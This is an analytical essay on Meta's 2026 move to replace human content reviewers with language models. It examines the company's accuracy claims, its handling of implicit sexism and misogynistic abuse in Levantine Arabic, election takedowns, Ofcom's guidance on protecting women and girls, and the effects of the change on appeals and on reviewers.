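Meta wrote in 2025 that language models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026 the company announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had long paid companies such as Accenture to supply moderators.

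Meta (2026) supported the plan with results from early tests. The new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They found twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. They also helped cut user reports of fake accounts for the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%.

None of these results concerned hate speech or sexism. Whether a shop is pretending to be a well-known sporting goods company is a matter of fact, but careful readers disagree about whether a compliment demeans women. A system that is excellent at finding fake shops may therefore be only mediocre at judging compliments.

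Meta said it would introduce the systems only after they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. It said people would continue to play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Its examples did not include appeals about single posts.

The Financial Times reported that by June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that would otherwise have gone to people, and that Meta planned to reach at least 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, took this to mean that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads, but the target doesn't cover all content. Older automated systems also already made many decisions without human review, and language models are now replacing people in reviewing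 the posts that those systems or users flag.

Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Reviewers applied the old rules before January 2025, so if Meta used any decisions from that period without relabeling them, it risked teaching the models rules it had dropped.

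Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Fasching and Lelkes found large differences between models' results on the same sentences, so the switch could change which posts Meta removes even if its policy stays the same. The Financial Times's sources said replacing reviewers would save Meta billions of dollars and help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied that this was the reason and said the models were better at the job.

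### What an average can hide

Meta's evidence for this is that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. The company repeated both figures in November. They may well be right, but an average over every kind of violation can hide a worse result on one of them. In this invented example, the models make 13% fewer mistakes overall and 50% more on hateful posts:

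| Type of content | Posts reviewed | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 900 | 80 | 57 |
| Hateful conduct | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 87 |

Good results in English could likewise hide poor ones in Arabic. Meta said in March that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The 98% figure does not measure how accurate the systems are in each language. To judge how well the models handle sexism, an outsider would need to know how many sexist posts they missed and how many acceptable posts they removed in each language, and Meta's statements include neither number.

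The significance of a 13% reduction in mistakes also depends on the human reviewers' error rate. If people misjudged 10% of posts, the models would misjudge 8.7%. If people misjudged 30%, the models would still misjudge about 26%. The total number of mistakes could rise, because models make reviewing cheaper and Meta might review more posts. Twice as many reviews with 13% fewer mistakes per review would produce 74% more mistakes.

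When annotators disagree about a sexist joke, whether a moderation decision counts as a mistake depends on whose label Meta treats as correct. If the testers generally prefer one reading of the rules, a model trained on similar decisions will seem more accurate than reviewers who read the rules differently.

Some Meta employees consider the testing inadequate. They complained to the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast and had too few measures of performance, which Meta disputes. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also reports one insider's claim that the models still removed harmless posts or hid them from other users.

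The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has asked the company to publish its test results. In March, its co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the models could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and improve moderation in languages Meta had served badly. They also warned that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, all of which are common in implicit sexism. They called for regular audits of actual performance and evidence on how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

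In October the Oversight Board began research on how companies should use language models for moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks for public comments on how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a person should review a post, how appeals should work and how outsiders could audit the systems. The Board can draw on its early access to Meta's system, but that access was confidential, so the eventual report may contain advice without the error rates behind it.

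### Takedowns during two elections

In autumn 2026 Meta faced complaints about wrongful restrictions during elections in Brazil and the United States. Wallace (2026) describes several in the Fortune article *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security systems had detected a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, reading profiles and posts.

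Neither explanation involves a language model misjudging what a post meant, so the case is better evidence about explanations than about how well models interpret posts. If the second explanation was correct, the first had directed the organisers to look for a fault in the wrong place.

In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of limiting the reach of his posts. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring his opponent, whose campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Prosecutors said the company had not fully complied, partly because it had not explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate.

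One of the 17 measures Meta listed for the court was a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta evidently thought a quick human check was a useful safeguard, but this measure did not cover ordinary users.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays employees' complaints, reported in the Guardian on 25 November, that the new AI models miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Some moderation teams had lost about half their staff. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case. Meta rejected the criticism, cited its 13% and 10% figures and noted that users can appeal.

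The employees and Meta could both be right. Models that make fewer mistakes on average could still make more on posts that depend on nuance, and staff who handle difficult cases would mainly see those posts. But the employees described what they had seen and gave no error rate to compare with Meta's.

Repro Uncensored, a monitoring group, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. Some of the increase may have occurred because more people knew about the group and reported to it, and the count doesn't show how many takedowns were wrong or which involved a language model.

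### Abuse in Levantine Arabic

Wrongful removals attract more attention than abuse that stays up, because an organisation whose account disappears will complain. *Online Misogyny in the Levant*, by the Arab digital rights organisation 7amleh, analyses 58,798 abusive posts in Levantine Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. The posts appeared on Facebook and X between 1 January and 22 April 2026.

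About 55% of the posts used language that degrades women, but only 21% of all the posts targeted a woman. Men were the targets of 46% of the misogynistic posts, or roughly 15,000. These posts typically attacked a man by degrading his mother, sister or wife.

Such an insult is hard to classify. Harassment rules cover attacks on an identifiable person, but the woman in the insult isn't part of the conversation. The post doesn't clearly fit hate speech rules either, because the writer is attacking one man rather than a protected group. A moderator could treat it as harassment of the man, but that would leave out the use of a woman's sexuality or honour to shame him. It would also be hard to label under the EDOS guidelines, which define sexism as abuse that targets women.

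Severity scales can also give these posts lower priority for review. In 7amleh's analysis, 54% of the abuse without gendered language reached the highest severity, compared with 18% of the abuse that degraded women. 7amleh argues that scales based on closeness to physical violence underrate threats to a woman's reputation or honour. An accusation of immorality may put a woman in danger from her own relatives even if it contains no threat of violence.

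Judging posts one at a time also misses the harm of repeated abuse against the same person. The researchers found 998 people, including 137 women, who had received abuse from at least five accounts on thirty or more days. A model could correctly rate each insult as minor without showing that the same woman had received hundreds. To detect this, a platform would have to count abuse by its target instead of by its author.

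7amleh's published summary gives no removal rates, so it can't show what share of such abuse Meta leaves up. CADE's *Arabic-speaking women face growing online harms as platform moderation gaps persist* describes individual cases, including those of women in Yemen who were blackmailed and struggled even to report it to Facebook. Local organisations eventually got the content removed. SMEX documents a fake sexual video of an Iraqi member of parliament, Aliya Nasif, which stayed on X after fact-checkers exposed it.

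Dialect makes detection harder. According to CADE, companies often train Arabic moderation systems mainly on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents. But people post in dialects, which have different everyday words and no standard spelling. A model that has seen an insult in only one spelling may not recognise it in another, and a word that is harmless in formal Arabic may be an insult in one city. Few public datasets of abuse exist for Levantine Arabic, so developers have little data to train or test a model.

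Coded insults are hard to recognize in any language because their meaning depends on who uses them. Someone who had never visited an incel forum could not tell from the word "foid" alone that it demeans women. A language model can learn such a word if enough people have explained it online, but users can invent another once moderators recognize it.

Translation doesn't solve this, because it can reverse a comment's meaning. In Brazil, the tool Meta uses to translate comments for readers turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio, future president", which made an insult look like support. A moderation system that translated posts before judging them could make the same kind of mistake.

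Local training data can improve detection a good deal. Meedan, a technology non-profit, worked with organisations in Kenya, Jordan and West Africa to collect examples of gendered abuse. *Misogyny by Design* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the better of two existing models detected 54% of the relevant examples in Swahili, while a model trained on the new data detected 75% with only a small loss of precision. A similar test would be a simple way to check Meta's claim that its new systems can adapt to regional slang and code words.

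### What Ofcom asks for and what it can enforce

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Most sexist remarks between adults are legal, so the Act does not require Meta to remove, for example, a joke about women drivers. In guidance on women and girls published in November 2025, the regulator Ofcom (2025) asked companies to do more than the Act requires.

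The guidance covers misogynistic abuse, coordinated harassment, stalking and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Among other things, companies should consider:

- asking users to think again before they post something harmful;
- suspending repeat abusers for a time;
- ending advertising income for misogynistic posts;
- limiting how fast people can post during a pile-on;
- letting a user block or report many accounts at once.

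Several of these measures would work even if a platform's classifier were poor. A woman who receives insults from fifty accounts can block them all, even if the classifier misses insults in that dialect. Others, such as the warning before posting, need a classifier but make its mistakes less harmful, since a user who sees an unnecessary warning can ignore it and post anyway.

These additional measures are voluntary. SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025) notes that the code has no statutory force. But Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025) explains that the guidance's "foundational steps" describe what companies should do to meet their existing legal duties. A company could therefore be breaking the law if it ignored those steps, but not if it declined to show warnings.

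Ofcom puts pressure on companies to follow the voluntary part mainly through publicity. It plans to report in summer 2027 on what each company has done and may then recommend changes to the law. The law on intimate images is already becoming stricter. In November 2026 Ofcom began consulting on how to implement a new legal duty to remove reported images within 48 hours.

The guidance also asks companies to give moderation teams specialised training on gender-based harm. When Meta replaces those teams with models, the nearest equivalent would be to write what that training covers into the models' instructions and test whether this improves their decisions on posts about women.

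### Finding the cause of a failure

An expert who knows Meta's rules well could find out why a particular sexist post stayed up. If the expert would also leave it up, the cause is the rule. For example, the rules allow a post arguing that women shouldn't be police officers, so a more accurate model wouldn't remove it and might leave up more posts like it. Meta would have to change the policy for such posts to be removed.

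If the expert would remove the post, the model has misread it. Meta bans unsupported claims that one sex is naturally less intelligent, so the joke that science can't be hard if even women can do it arguably breaks the rule. A model could miss this because the joke only implies the claim. Misreading also causes wrongful removals. Meta allows people to quote an insult to condemn it if their intention is clear, so a model that removes clear counterspeech is misapplying the policy. Better training data or clearer instructions could help with both mistakes.

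The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) describes a Facebook post that mocked an injured Syrian activist and said she had got what she deserved. A user reported the post three times in 2023, but Meta's system automatically closed the reports when nobody had reviewed them within 48 hours, and the post stayed up for nearly two years. This happened before Meta handed reviews to language models. A model could have read all three reports in seconds, so automation might have prevented this failure.

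But automation can also make mistakes harder to correct if the company cuts the staff who handle complaints. How much this matters depends on how many people complain. Suppose human reviewers make 5,000 mistakes and models make 13% fewer, or 4,350. Suppose also that a fully staffed team corrects 80% of the mistakes that users challenge, while a reduced team corrects 40%. The number left uncorrected is

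mistakes × (1 − share challenged × share of those corrected)

| Share of mistakes that users challenge | Uncorrected with human reviewers and a full team | Uncorrected with models and a reduced team |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,600 | 4,176 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 3,480 |

With these invented correction rates, the models leave fewer mistakes as long as users challenge less than about 29% of the mistakes. Most users probably challenge few decisions, which favours the models. People who rely on their accounts for work or campaigning are more likely to appeal, so they would lose more from the staff cuts. EU law bans purely automated appeal decisions, so Meta has to keep some staff for appeals in the EU.

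### What reviewers are spared

Reviewing posts can be harmful work. Former moderators have sued Facebook, saying that the job gave them post-traumatic stress disorder. Harrison Dupré describes how Meta outsourced some of the work to SAMA, a company in Kenya whose poorly paid staff looked at some of the most disturbing material on the internet. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people felt noticeably worse after reading 12 tweets, which a full-time reviewer may read in a few minutes.

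The Oversight Board says that sparing reviewers from having to view harmful content is among the main benefits of language models. The case is strongest for graphic violence and sexual abuse, because viewing these images does the most damage and deciding what to do with them often takes little judgment. In its March plan, Meta described repetitive reviews of graphic content as work better suited to technology.

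The case for replacing human reviewers is weaker for implicit sexism. A condescending compliment is unlikely to traumatise a reviewer, although reading hundreds a day may wear her down, and a knowledgeable person can help most in deciding whether it breaks a rule. The case is mixed for threats and degrading insults. They can distress a reviewer, especially if she belongs to the group under attack, but those written in dialect or coded language are among the easiest for a model to misread.

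When a model fails to remove an abusive post, other people read it in place of a reviewer. A reviewer who removes the post early spares many of them, perhaps including the woman it is about, who, unlike the reviewer, is not paid to read it. A model that correctly removes the post spares the reviewer too, so the benefit to reviewers depends largely on the models' accuracy.

Automation also ends jobs, and a contractor in Kenya might prefer safer work and better pay to no work. The remaining reviewers could have a harder job than before if the models handle the easy posts and leave them only the worst and most disputed ones. Meta could limit this by employing enough people to rotate between difficult and ordinary posts, and by having them check a random sample of the models' decisions. The sample would include many harmless posts and would also let Meta estimate the models' error rate for each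 language and rule.
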